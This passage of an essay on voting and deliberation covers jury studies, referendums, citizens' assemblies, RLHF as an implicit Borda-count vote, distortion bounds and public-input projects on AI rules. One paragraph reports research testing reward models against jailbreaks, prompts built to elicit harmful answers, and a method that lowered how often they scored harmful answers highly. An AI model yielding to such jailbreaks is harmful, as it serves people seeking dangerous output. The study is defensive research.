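The juries that didn't need unanimity took their first votes sooner, their large factions attracted members faster, and members of their small factions were less likely to speak. They were also slightly more likely to be what Hastie and colleagues called verdict-driven, which means that a jury votes early and then argues in camps, each defending a verdict. An evidence-driven jury goes through the evidence together before it discusses verdicts or votes.

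Hastie and colleagues thought these results favoured unanimity, partly because only juries that didn't have to be unanimous convicted anyone of first-degree murder, which they considered excessive on the facts. Saltzburg wasn't persuaded. He thought a reasonable jury could have reached any of the four possible verdicts, and that unanimous juries might settle on second-degree murder because it is a natural compromise. By chance, the juries that needed ten votes started with more members who favoured first-degree murder. Ten of them had between four and six such members, and four of these ten convicted on that charge. Only five of the unanimous juries had as many, and none of those five convicted on it. With so few juries, that difference could easily be due to chance.

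Saltzburg also pointed out that nobody had told the majority-rule juries to keep listening once they had enough votes. Many jurors had served before and knew that unanimity was the normal requirement, so they may have thought the researchers wanted them to stop at ten or eight votes. A judge who told them to hear everyone out might have reduced the effect of the rule.

Ellsworth (1989), in *Are Twelve Heads Better Than One?*, examined early voting more closely, using a slightly shortened version of the same film. She analysed the first hour of discussion in 18 mock juries, nine of which began with a vote. The nine that waited talked more, spent more time on the important issues and brought out more facts. This fits Hastie and colleagues' explanation that people who have publicly taken a position feel committed to it and spend their time defending it.

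The findings aren't conclusive, because the juries decided for themselves when to vote. Impatient or confident jurors may have been keener to vote early, and would have discussed the evidence less thoroughly anyway. Early votes did make the discussion a little more organized, since jurors could see who held an unusual view and ask them to explain it.

Waiting to vote didn't help the juries with the law, either. Discussion corrected most mistakes about the facts, but when a jury changed its position on a point of law, it was almost as likely to replace a correct statement with a wrong one as to fix a mistake. Jurors who had deliberated did no better on a test of the judge's instructions than people who had only watched the film of the trial. Jurors could check one another's memories of the trial, but apparently they could not recognize the right legal definition when they heard it.

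A secret straw poll might keep the benefit of an early vote without the commitment. In *Deliberative Voting* (2014), the political theorist Alfred Moore and the psychologist Kieran O'Doherty defend using such votes within a discussion to find out whether a group's apparent agreement is real. Suppose the tenants seem to have settled on the roof after an hour, and the chair passes round slips of paper for a non-binding vote. If four slips say "boiler", some tenants have stopped arguing without being convinced, and the chair knows to restart the discussion by asking what still worries people.

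### What people learn from having to vote

Dewey believed that the prospect of a vote makes people discuss and consult beforehand. If he was right, people who vote directly on policies should know more about politics than people who vote only for representatives.

In *Are Voters Better Informed When They Have a Larger Say in Politics?* (2004), Matthias Benz and Alois Stutzer compared Swiss cantons with stronger and weaker rights to vote on policy, and European countries that had or hadn't held referendums on European integration. They found that people with more say were better informed about politics. In *Educated by Initiative* (2004), Daniel Smith and Caroline Tolbert argued that ballot measures have similar benefits in American states.

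Later work is less encouraging. *Do Ballot Initiatives Increase General Political Knowledge?*, by Nicholas Seabrook, Joshua Dyck and Edward Lascher (2015), matched voters in states with ballot initiatives to similar voters in states without them and found no relationship between initiatives and knowledge. Any comparison between places is open to the objection that better-informed populations may demand more votes, so the matched comparison deserves more weight, at least for the United States.

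The studies may also be measuring different things. A campaign over a power plant could teach the people of Aldham a lot about power plants without teaching them which party controls the legislature. They could also learn falsehoods about the plant, since the prospect of a vote gives campaigners a reason to print misleading leaflets as well as to supply information.

Oregon tried to deal with this problem by having a small panel of voters deliberate on ballot measures. In its Citizens' Initiative Review, now suspended for lack of money, about two dozen voters spent several days questioning advocates and experts about a measure, then wrote a page of key findings and arguments for the official pamphlet that every voter received. John Gastil and Katherine Knobloch, who describe the reviews in *Hope for Democracy* (2020), studied them for a decade and found that reading the panel's page improved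 voters' knowledge of the measures. In Aldham, such a panel could have discovered the printer's mistake and told the whole town that the plant would cost £90 million, though voters could easily have ignored the pamphlet.

### A vote as a judgment

The votes discussed so far express preferences, except under the jury theorem, which assumes a correct answer. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that citizens should never vote on their preferences. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he wrote that an assembly voting on a law is asked whether the proposal agrees with the general will, not whether the assembly likes it. The general will is what the citizens will as members of a community with a common good. Each voter gives an opinion on that question. In Rousseau's view, someone who loses the vote learns that she was mistaken about the general will, so she has not had to submit to other people's wishes.

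Joshua Cohen gave this idea a more precise form in *An Epistemic Conception of Democracy* (1986), partly in reply to Riker. In his account, decisions are correct if they meet a standard, such as justice or the common good, that doesn't depend on how anyone votes. Votes express beliefs about which policies meet that standard. People adjust these beliefs as they make decisions, partly because other people's beliefs are evidence about the right answer.

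Voting does more than register what people already think, because the count can give them a reason to change their minds even when nobody has given them an argument. Suppose eleven tenants vote on whether the boiler will last the winter, and each has an independent 60% chance of being right. A tenant who loses the vote six to five should now think it 60% likely that the majority is right. If she loses nine to two, she should put the chance at about 94%.

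If the tenants were each voting for what they would like, she would learn from a nine-to-two defeat only that her tastes were unusual, and she would have no reason to change them. So whether a vote can change minds depends partly on what question the voters think they are answering.

The ballot doesn't reveal which question each voter was answering. Some of Burley's voters may have asked whether the power plant would be good for the town, and others whether it would be good for them. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff called this the mixed-motivation problem in 1994. When voters answer different questions, the total may measure neither the majority's interest nor its opinion about the common good. Someone on the losing side then can't tell how many of the majority's votes are evidence that she was wrong. She can learn even less from the votes of people who voted strategically or who all relied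 on the same leaflet.

Treating votes as judgments doesn't remove the problems with counting them. Arrow's theorem applies to any rankings, including rankings of what is best for the group. The three judges in the contract case were stating judgments, and their majority views still contradicted one another.

Rousseau and Cohen also draw opposite conclusions about discussion. Rousseau feared that factions would form and vote as blocs, and he thought well-informed citizens would find the general will most reliably if they didn't communicate before voting. Cohen made changes of belief part of the process, and three years later he put the exchange of reasons at the centre of the essay on legitimacy described earlier.

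### From an assembly to a referendum

A citizens' assembly followed by a referendum is meant to combine careful discussion among a few people with a vote open to everyone. Three well-known cases had very different outcomes.

| | Proposal | Vote in favour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2005 | A new electoral system | 57.7% | Failed, because it needed 60% |
| Ireland, 2018 | Removing the constitutional ban on abortion | 66.4% | Passed |
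| Ireland, 2024 | Widening the constitutional definition of the family | 32.3% | Failed |
| Ireland, 2024 | Replacing the clause on women's duties in the home with one on family care | 26.1% | Failed |

The government of British Columbia chose 160 citizens, almost entirely by lot, to spend most of 2004 considering how the province should elect its legislature. The members knew the whole electorate would vote on anything they proposed, and this affected their discussions. After studying the options, they leaned towards a system in which voters elect some legislators locally and others come from lists that the parties draw up. They then went back to their districts to hear from the public, and found that people distrusted parties and didn't want to give them more power. The assembly took a series of straw polls and turned to the single transferable vote, in which voters rank individual candidates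 and each district elects several of them. It adopted this proposal by 146 votes to 7.

The referendum therefore influenced the assembly months before anyone cast a ballot. The members had to consider what people outside the room would accept and why, a question that a group that only advises ministers can more easily avoid. Whether this improved their decision is debatable. They may have learned about a real drawback of party lists, or they may simply have given up the system they thought best for one they could persuade voters to accept.

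Most of the province's voters then supported a system that few of them had studied. Fred Cutler, Richard Johnston and colleagues found in *Deliberation, Information, and Trust* (2008) that people who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote for its proposal, and that many did so because they trusted its members rather than because they understood the new system. When British Columbia voted on much the same proposal again in 2009, only 39% supported it. The assembly had disbanded more than four years earlier, so voters had fewer reminders of why they might trust it.

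The Irish assembly that considered abortion had 99 randomly chosen members and a judge as its chair. In April 2017, 64% of the members who voted recommended legalizing abortion without restriction as to reasons, most of them with a limit on the length of pregnancy. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, and the government published an outline of the law it would introduce if voters removed the ban. The public's vote a year later was close to the assembly's, but this doesn't show that the assembly changed many minds. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote. The assembly's main influence may have been on politicians, who learned that ordinary citizens would support more than most politicians had been willing to propose.

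In 2024, Irish voters rejected two amendments that the government had rewritten from the proposals of another assembly, which met in 2020 and 2021. The assembly wanted the constitution to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community. The government's text committed the state only to "strive to support" care that family members give one another, and some campaigners for disabled people opposed it as too weak. The family amendment referred to "durable relationships", and opponents complained that nobody could say what this covered. The defeat is therefore poor evidence that the public disagreed with the assembly, but it does show that a deliberative body's reputation isn't enough to pass a proposal that politicians have rewritten.

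Voters who never attended an assembly can come to share its changed view by learning its reasons and finding them convincing, as readers of Oregon's pamphlet could, or by trusting its members, as many people did in British Columbia. Such trust can be sensible. Suppose a voter in Burley hears that a hundred residents chosen by lot questioned the engineers for a month and that ninety then opposed the plant. She has learned something relevant even if nobody tells her what the engineers said. This changes her preference by the informational route described earlier.

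In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont objects to this kind of trust. She argues that citizens who follow a mini-public without knowing its reasons defer blindly to people they can't hold to account, and that democracy requires the public itself to be persuaded. A referendum partly meets her objection, because voters can reject the proposal, as they did in Ireland. It also weakens Gat's charge that deliberation leads to rule by a temporary elite, since the assembly's members have one vote each, like everyone else.

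But a voter who relies on trust accepts the assembly's conclusion without learning the reasoning behind it. If a neighbour who lives downwind of the plant asks why she voted for it, she can only say that ninety people like her thought it best. She may well have chosen the better option, but she can't give the neighbour the reasons that deliberative democrats think a majority owes to the people it outvotes.

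## Human preference data as votes in AI training

People who vote in a referendum know that they are voting. People who rate a chatbot's answers may not, but developers combine their ratings into a decision about how the chatbot should behave. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict text, and RLHF then shapes its behaviour in four steps:

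1. The developer collects prompts, and the model produces two or more answers to each.
2. A person, called a rater or annotator, compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.
3. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score.
4. The developer trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, while limiting how far it can move from its earlier behaviour.

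The third step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a single score and derives from the scores how often one answer should beat another:

P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Here r(a) is the score of answer a. Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time, and an answer that is one point ahead should win about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice, a neural network calculates the score from the text, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

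The formula allows for inconsistent choices but gives each answer only one score. If two raters disagree because they want different things, their choices look the same in the data as one rater choosing inconsistently.

### Why this is a vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the scores fitted by this procedure put the answers in the same order as a known voting rule, the Borda count, if raters have different preferences, there is plenty of data, and every pair of answers is equally likely to come up. Suppose five raters rank three answers as follows.

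| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three raters | A | B | C |
| Two raters | B | C | A |

A majority prefers A to both B and C. But in a Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, B wins with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 2.

Suppose that each rater compares every pair once and always picks the answer they rank higher. A wins 6 of its 10 comparisons, B wins 7 and C wins 2, the same as their Borda scores. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. Under these scores, B has a 58% chance of beating A, although A won three of their five comparisons.

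B scores higher than A because the best fit makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. B has more wins than A, and the formula predicts that only if B's score is higher. The developer will then train the chatbot towards B, even though most of the raters prefer A.

This outcome isn't obviously bad, since two of the five raters like A least and nobody likes B least. But a developer who runs RLHF may never have decided that a widely acceptable answer should beat the majority's favourite.

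The result also has the weaknesses of the Borda count. If the developer leaves C out, the same five raters put A first by three to two, so whoever chooses which answers to compare can affect the winner, as a chair can by setting the order of voting. The three raters who prefer A could also make it win by falsely claiming that C is better than B. A would then win 6 comparisons, C 5 and B 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences. A paid rater who never sees the other ratings has little chance to do this, but an organized group of users might if a company trains its chatbot on their feedback.

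### When some raters care more

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to American colleges. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from low-income families. If 80% of the users are well off and would rather read something else, most comparisons go against mentioning the grant, and the chatbot learns to leave it out. This saves most users a little reading, but some of the others may never find out how they could afford college.

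They call a user's income in this example hidden context, meaning anything that affects the ratings but is missing from the reward model's input. The fitted scores can still rank the answers by average value despite hidden context, for example when raters' opinions of every answer vary around its average in the same random way. But no method that uses only comparisons can guarantee this ranking, however many comparisons it has.

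Hidden context can also come from raters' instructions. The AI company Anthropic published a dataset in which some raters were asked to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on it and tested them with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of the jailbreaks. One trained only on harmlessness did so for 3.7%, but was no better than chance at recognizing helpful answers. One trained on both scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1%.

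Their remedy replaces each answer's single score with a range of possible scores, which is wide when the ratings conflict. A cautious developer can then judge an answer by the low end of its range. In the more successful of two versions, this reduced the jailbreak rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The researchers tested the reward models rather than chatbots trained with them, so the benefit in practice could be smaller. The method also detects only that ratings conflict, so someone still has to work out why.

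### How much a voting rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how far RLHF can fall short of giving users the greatest average benefit. They measured this with distortion, a term from social choice theory for the largest possible ratio of the average benefit of the best choice to that of the choice a method makes. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average benefit they could have had.

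In this model, each user gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each answer, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses that user's benefits to set the probability of choosing one answer over another. A number β sets how closely choices follow benefits. When β is 5, a user who gets 1 from one answer and 0 from another picks the better one 99% of the time, but only 62% of the time if the benefits differ by 0.1. This inconsistency is useful because weak preferences tend to produce close votes. If people always chose the answer they preferred, the comparisons would contain no information about strength of feeling, and the worst-case loss would grow with the number of answers.

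Even so, every rule can lose some average benefit. Suppose β is 5 and the answer about grants is worth 1 to about 20% of users and nothing to the rest. Many other answers are each worth 0.1 to the other 80% and nothing to the minority. The minority almost always picks the grant answer, and the majority picks it 38% of the time because it cares so little about the difference. If the minority's share is just right, at close to 20%, every answer wins half its comparisons. If each user also makes only one comparison, the data look like coin tosses, so no rule can find the grant answer except by luck, even though its average benefit is about 0.20, compared with 0.08 for any other.

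Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β), which is about 2.5 when β is 5 and close to β/2 when β is large. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this minimum. It looks for a mix of answers that would win at least half its comparisons against any other mix the model is allowed to produce, rather than fitting a score to each answer.

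When β is large, RLHF has a distortion of at least about β, roughly twice the minimum. Its distortion can be much higher when the model has to stay close to its earlier behaviour, as in the fourth step of training. Suppose, again with β at 5, that three answers have these benefits.

| | Answer D | Answer E | Answer F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose also that nearly every comparison involves F, so raters hardly ever compare D with E. F almost always wins, but E beats it 3.6% of the time because a few users love E, while D beats it only 3.2% of the time, so E gets a higher score than D. If the model rarely produced F before training and can't move far from its earlier behaviour, training can only move it towards D or E. It learns to produce E, which is worth 0.03 to the average user, although D is worth 0.19. As β increases, the gap in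 examples like this can grow exponentially.

The researchers constructed these examples to find the limits of each method, so they don't show what RLHF usually loses. Nash learning is not always better, either. If the first five raters always choose according to their rankings, Nash learning picks A, which beats both other answers. But suppose the three raters who prefer A value it at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other two value B at 1 and A at 0. A is then worth 3 in total and B 4.7, so the Borda count makes the better choice by picking B.

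The same calculation ranks whole AI systems. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows visitors answers from two anonymous models and fits Bradley-Terry scores to the visitors' choices. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top-ranked model could be much less useful to the average visitor than a lower-ranked one, and that the ranking can depend heavily on which models the site compares.

### Choosing the rule on purpose

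In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a survey of research on learned voting rules, An and Du (2026) argue that developers choose a voting rule even if they don't mean to. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly a model fits its data. The Bradley-Terry loss leads to something like a Borda count, and a different loss would lead to a different rule.

Developers could therefore choose a rule first, then look for a loss that produces it. The survey describes one based on Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals each option beats by a majority. With the five raters, A beats two answers, B beats one and C beats none, so A wins. Training needs a loss that changes smoothly as the scores change, but a single vote can flip a majority, so the loss only approximates the rule. An and Du helped develop this technique themselves, and its main support so far is mathematical.

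The survey also reports reasons for caution. Levin Hornischer and Zoi Terzopoulou found that a neural network can learn to predict a voting rule's winners accurately yet violate the conditions that define the rule. Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig point out that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce countless answers and changes during training. Theorems such as Arrow's may therefore not carry over directly. An and Du leave open who should choose the rule and how others could challenge that choice.

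### A vote on driving dilemmas

An earlier project chose its voting rules openly. The Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016, asked visitors whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018) used the answers of 1.3 million people to build a system that could decide new dilemmas of this kind.

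The system used each person's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to features such as the number of victims and their ages. It averaged these weights into one model of the whole group and used that model to predict how the group would vote on a new dilemma. The researchers proved that a family of voting rules, including the Borda count and Copeland's rule, would all pick the option that scored highest in the combined model. The choice between these rules made no difference because the averaging had already reduced the differences between people to noise around a single scale.

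Critics objected to holding a vote at all. In *The Dark Side of the "Moral Machine"* (2021), the philosopher Hubert Etienne warned against using the answers to decide how cars ought to behave, and argued that ethical decisions are not suited to this kind of computation. In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving had already said that cars must not distinguish between potential victims by age or sex, whereas visitors to the website generally preferred to spare the young. The visitors' answers couldn't settle whether the commission was right, because the website hadn't asked them to consider the case for treating everyone alike.

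The system remained a research demonstration, but some of its designers applied the idea at a Pittsburgh charity that delivers surplus food, a project described in *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019). Donors, volunteers, staff and organizations that received food helped build models of their own views about who should get each delivery, and a Borda count combined the models' rankings. Unlike visitors to the Moral Machine, the participants could examine the models that would vote on their behalf and judge whether the models represented their views. This gave them a chance to reconsider their views before the count, though they did so mainly on their own.

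### What a click leaves out

Suppose the five raters are judging replies to someone who asks whether to lend money to his brother. Reply A is a blunt no, B suggests questions to think about, and C politely declines to advise. One rater prefers A to B because she thinks family loans end badly, another because A is shorter, and a third because he misread B. The reward model receives three identical votes for A over B. A different aggregation rule could change how much these votes count, but it couldn't recover the raters' reasons.

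Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this is a problem with the data rather than the counting. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty or kindness. A preference between two answers shows only which one the person thinks is better, and without knowing why, nobody can reliably predict how that person would judge a new case. The rater who dislikes family loans would probably reject a short reply that encouraged one, while the rater who likes short replies might prefer it.

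Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that raters usually judge whether an answer meets a particular standard, such as being helpful or harmless, rather than report what they want for themselves. In their example, most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories, but this doesn't tell the developer whether they think such a chatbot would be right, all things considered. And if most raters don't notice a certain kind of insult, counting their opinions of what is harmful will produce a system that keeps insulting people that way.

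*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three purposes that ratings could serve. Raters may extend the developer's own judgment, supply evidence about a question that has an answer, or have authority to decide how the system behaves. A rater who disagrees with the developer makes a mistake in the first case, may be the only person who is right in the second, and casts a legitimate vote in the third. How ratings should be combined depends on which purpose the developer intends. If raters aren't told, different raters may answer different questions, as Jonathan Wolff feared voters do.

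Many of the ratings are also unstable or conflict with one another. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an agreement rate of only 63% for Anthropic's annotators, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that the same person may judge differently under different working conditions. A tired or hurried rating still counts as much as a careful one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) treats inconsistency as a test of whether a rating expresses a real preference.

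*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current training methods treat preferences as if they were the same for everyone and never changed. This criticism resembles Elster's complaint that social choice theory takes preferences as given, but RLHF also lacks the campaign and debate that normally precede an election.

In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) object that datasets often leave out examples on which raters disagree, although these are the cases where people's values conflict. They wrote 91 prompts that involved conflicting aims, disagreement between the people affected, or missing information, and collected answers from four current models. Only 13.7% of the 364 answers recognized the difficulty and dealt with it properly, or 27.2% counting partial successes. The results suggest that a model can give acceptable answers on average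 and still handle disagreement badly, but the prompts were artificial, and the test can't show whether filtered training data caused the failures.

### Can a better vote answer the critics?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would train AI systems to meet standards suited to their roles, rather than to satisfy preferences. The people affected would negotiate these standards, and ideally each of them would receive a justification that nobody could reasonably reject. This is close to what Gutmann and Thompson ask of democratic decisions. Their proposal leaves a place for RLHF. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that comparisons can help a system learn a standard such as harmlessness, but they object to treating the comparisons as the standard itself.

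Social choice theorists can reply that people will disagree about standards too. An and Du note that even when a developer trains a model on a written list of principles, often called a constitution, somebody has to decide whose principles to include and which take priority. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people will agree more easily on principles than on a way to rank every outcome. Where people can't agree, they suggest using the standards people would hypothetically accept, or letting each group run its own system if this does little harm to others. But somebody has to judge what people would accept, and separate systems don't help when one group's chatbot harms another group.

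A better rule could also protect minorities without waiting for agreement. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing a statement that a divided group can accept by giving every subgroup a veto in proportion to its size. A subgroup with 30% of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. Among the five raters, the two who rank A last make up 40% of the group, so they can block A if they both prefer more than 60% of the answers to it. They prefer two of the three, which is enough. All five together can block C, because they all prefer B to it. The three who prefer A to B cannot block B, because they prefer only a third of the answers to it and would need more than 40%. B is the only answer left.

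How much protection this gives depends on which alternatives the developer includes, since they determine how many options each subgroup must prefer. The veto still uses only rankings, so it is just as effective if the two raters block A because they misunderstood it.

An and Du therefore list the design of the ballot as an open problem, and ask whether raters should submit their reasons as well as their choices. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes such a procedure for labelling short passages of text. Researchers look for passages that several language models label differently. Experts must then give a label and a rationale for each passage, and a language model uses their answers to revise the labelling instructions. Asking for reasons could have revealed that one of the five raters had misread B. But raters who give their reasons only to a researcher don't hear each other's,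 so a rater who overlooked something may still overlook it.

### Raters who exchange reasons

Some researchers have let raters respond to one another before giving a final label. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked some online workers to justify their answers to a difficult language task, and others to reconsider theirs after reading an argument for the opposite answer. Individual workers became more accurate, and the full procedure did better than simple voting with the same budget. The gain matters most when the majority starts out wrong, because adding voters then makes the result worse, as Condorcet's theorem predicts.

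MicroTalk allowed only a single exchange of written arguments. Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) developed *Cicero*, which let pairs of workers with different answers discuss them back and forth in real time. When workers had to work out what a sentence implied about a person, these discussions raised their accuracy by more than twice as much as a single exchange did.

Doctors have used discussion to produce labels for medical AI. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2018), in *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards*, compared majority votes among eye specialists with the conclusions specialists reached after discussing the same images of the retina. When the two differed, the most common reason was that the majority had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. A specialist who noticed them could point them out to the others during discussion, but a majority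 vote would have discarded the observation.

These tasks mostly had correct answers. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) compared a fairly objective labelling task with a more subjective one. They found that discussion could improve accuracy, but whether it resolved a disagreement depended partly on why people had disagreed. A rater who misread an answer can correct the mistake, but raters who want different things from a chatbot may still disagree after an hour of discussion. The developer would then at least learn that the disagreement isn't an error.

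Discussion can also make raters less independent, as it can with voters, and it takes much longer than clicking on a preferred response. Developers could limit the added time by reserving discussion for comparisons on which raters disagree, but they would have to stop discarding those comparisons.

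## Public input on AI rules, by vote and by deliberation

Raters who compare a chatbot's answers usually follow the developer's instructions. Since 2023, several AI companies have also asked members of the public what the rules should be. Some had people vote on short statements, and others organized weekends of briefing and discussion. These methods differ in how much chance they give people to revise their views and in whether anyone has to act on the result.

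### Voting on statements

Polis, an open-source website for consulting large groups, gives people little chance to revise their views. Participants read one another's short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements but can't reply to anyone else's, which prevents quarrels but also reasoned exchange. The software sorts participants into groups that vote alike and looks for statements that all the groups tend to support.

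One of Polis's measures multiplies the groups' approval rates. Suppose Polis sorts 1,000 people into groups of 700 and 300. If 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller approve of one statement, it has 69% approval overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If 68% and 66% approve of another, it has about 67% approval overall and scores 0.68 × 0.66 = 0.45, so it ranks higher. Anyone who wants a statement to rank high therefore has a reason to word it so that the other group can accept it. This may change what people propose, even if it doesn't change their preferences.

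In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to write a constitution for a chatbot. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, so the developer needs fewer human ratings. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 1,000 Americans cast some 38,000 votes on more than 1,100 statements. The researchers kept the statements with wide support across opinion groups, merged and reworded them into principles, and trained a model on the result.

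About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias than the one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. On contentious topics, the public's model tended to recast the question in positive terms rather than refuse to answer.

The selection excluded statements that divided the groups. One said that AI should put the common good above individual rights, and another said that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. The vote identified what people already agreed on but gave them no chance to work through their disagreements.

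The public's constitution applied only to a research model, though in 2024 Anthropic added one of its principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. Even a principle that a company adopts may have little effect. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained on a constitution follows the individual principles in it.

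*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. The objection is only partly fair, since a statement needed support in every group that Polis found. But Polis groups people who vote alike on many statements. If 50 blind participants are spread evenly across both groups and object to one statement, the statement can still win 95% approval in each.

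A consultation can also choose several statements instead of looking for a single consensus. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) compared ways of doing this on data from Remesh, a platform where participants vote on only a few of one another's opinions and a model fills in the votes they didn't cast. They tested a condition called justified representation, which protects groups large enough to deserve a statement. If five statements are chosen for 1,000 people, then whenever 200 of them approve the same statement, at least one of the 200 must approve one of the five. The other 199 may approve none of the five, so they also tested a stricter condition under which each chosen statement has to represent about the same number of people. No method was best by every standard, but their own rule, which adds a preference for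 varied statements, gave the best balance when the list was short.

### Rankings with reasons

OpenAI has asked the public about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In February 2025, it reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people who reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a larger exercise with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained the ranking. They also scored ready-made criteria for judging the answers and wrote their own.

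OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends on how the model interpreted the Spec, which is vague in places. OpenAI warns that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation.

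The explanations were useful. For example, a researcher who read them inferred that participants would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs that a user was suicidal, which an automated analysis of the same data had missed. But participants gave their reasons only to OpenAI, not to each other. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged each case in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and that better methods would give them more context and more time to deliberate.

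OpenAI's staff turned the rankings and reasons into proposed changes. After an internal review, the company adopted some, postponed others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they were impractical. The researchers didn't show the final proposals to the participants, who therefore had no chance to correct any misunderstandings. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

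### Which value is wiser?

Most consultations record what people want now. In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman instead asked people which changes of mind would be improvements. Their method, which OpenAI funded, produces what they call a moral graph.

A language model first interviews each participant about what a chatbot should pay attention to when, for example, a man asks it whether to lend money to his brother. One participant might say that the chatbot should help the man work out whether he can afford to lose the money. Another might want it to help him notice what he is afraid will happen if he refuses. The model writes up each answer as a value. Participants then read a short story about somebody who used to advise people by the first value and now advises them by the second, and judge whether this person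 has become wiser. Each value is a point in a graph, and an arrow leads from one value to another if participants judged the second to be wiser in that context.

A trial with 500 Americans used three deliberately divisive prompts, including a request for advice about abortion. Among the participants, 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't ranked as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had looked for advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although the researchers hadn't given anyone extra weight as an expert.

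Of these methods, this one comes closest to building the revision of preferences into the ballot. A participant can vote for a value that she didn't hold when she arrived, and the graph records her judgment. But she is judging an imaginary adviser, and the story comes from a language model rather than from someone who holds the other value and could explain it. The arrows also come from votes, so they could form a majority cycle, in which case no value would be the wisest.

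### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind named an AI mediator after Habermas, and described it in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). It works with small groups whose members write to the machine and not to each other:

1. Each member writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
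3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner. The machine goes through steps 2 and 3 four times, which leaves four statements.
4. The members rank the four statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
5. Each member writes a critique of the winning statement.
6. The language model drafts new statements that take account of the critiques, and the members rank these in turn.

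More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer and less biased. Group members' opinions also tended to move closer together. Results were similar in an online citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

People vote at two points in the procedure. In the first round, they see four of the 64 drafts, after predicted rankings have eliminated the other 60. If the reward model predicts someone's preferences incorrectly, the statement she would have liked best may be eliminated before she can vote for it.

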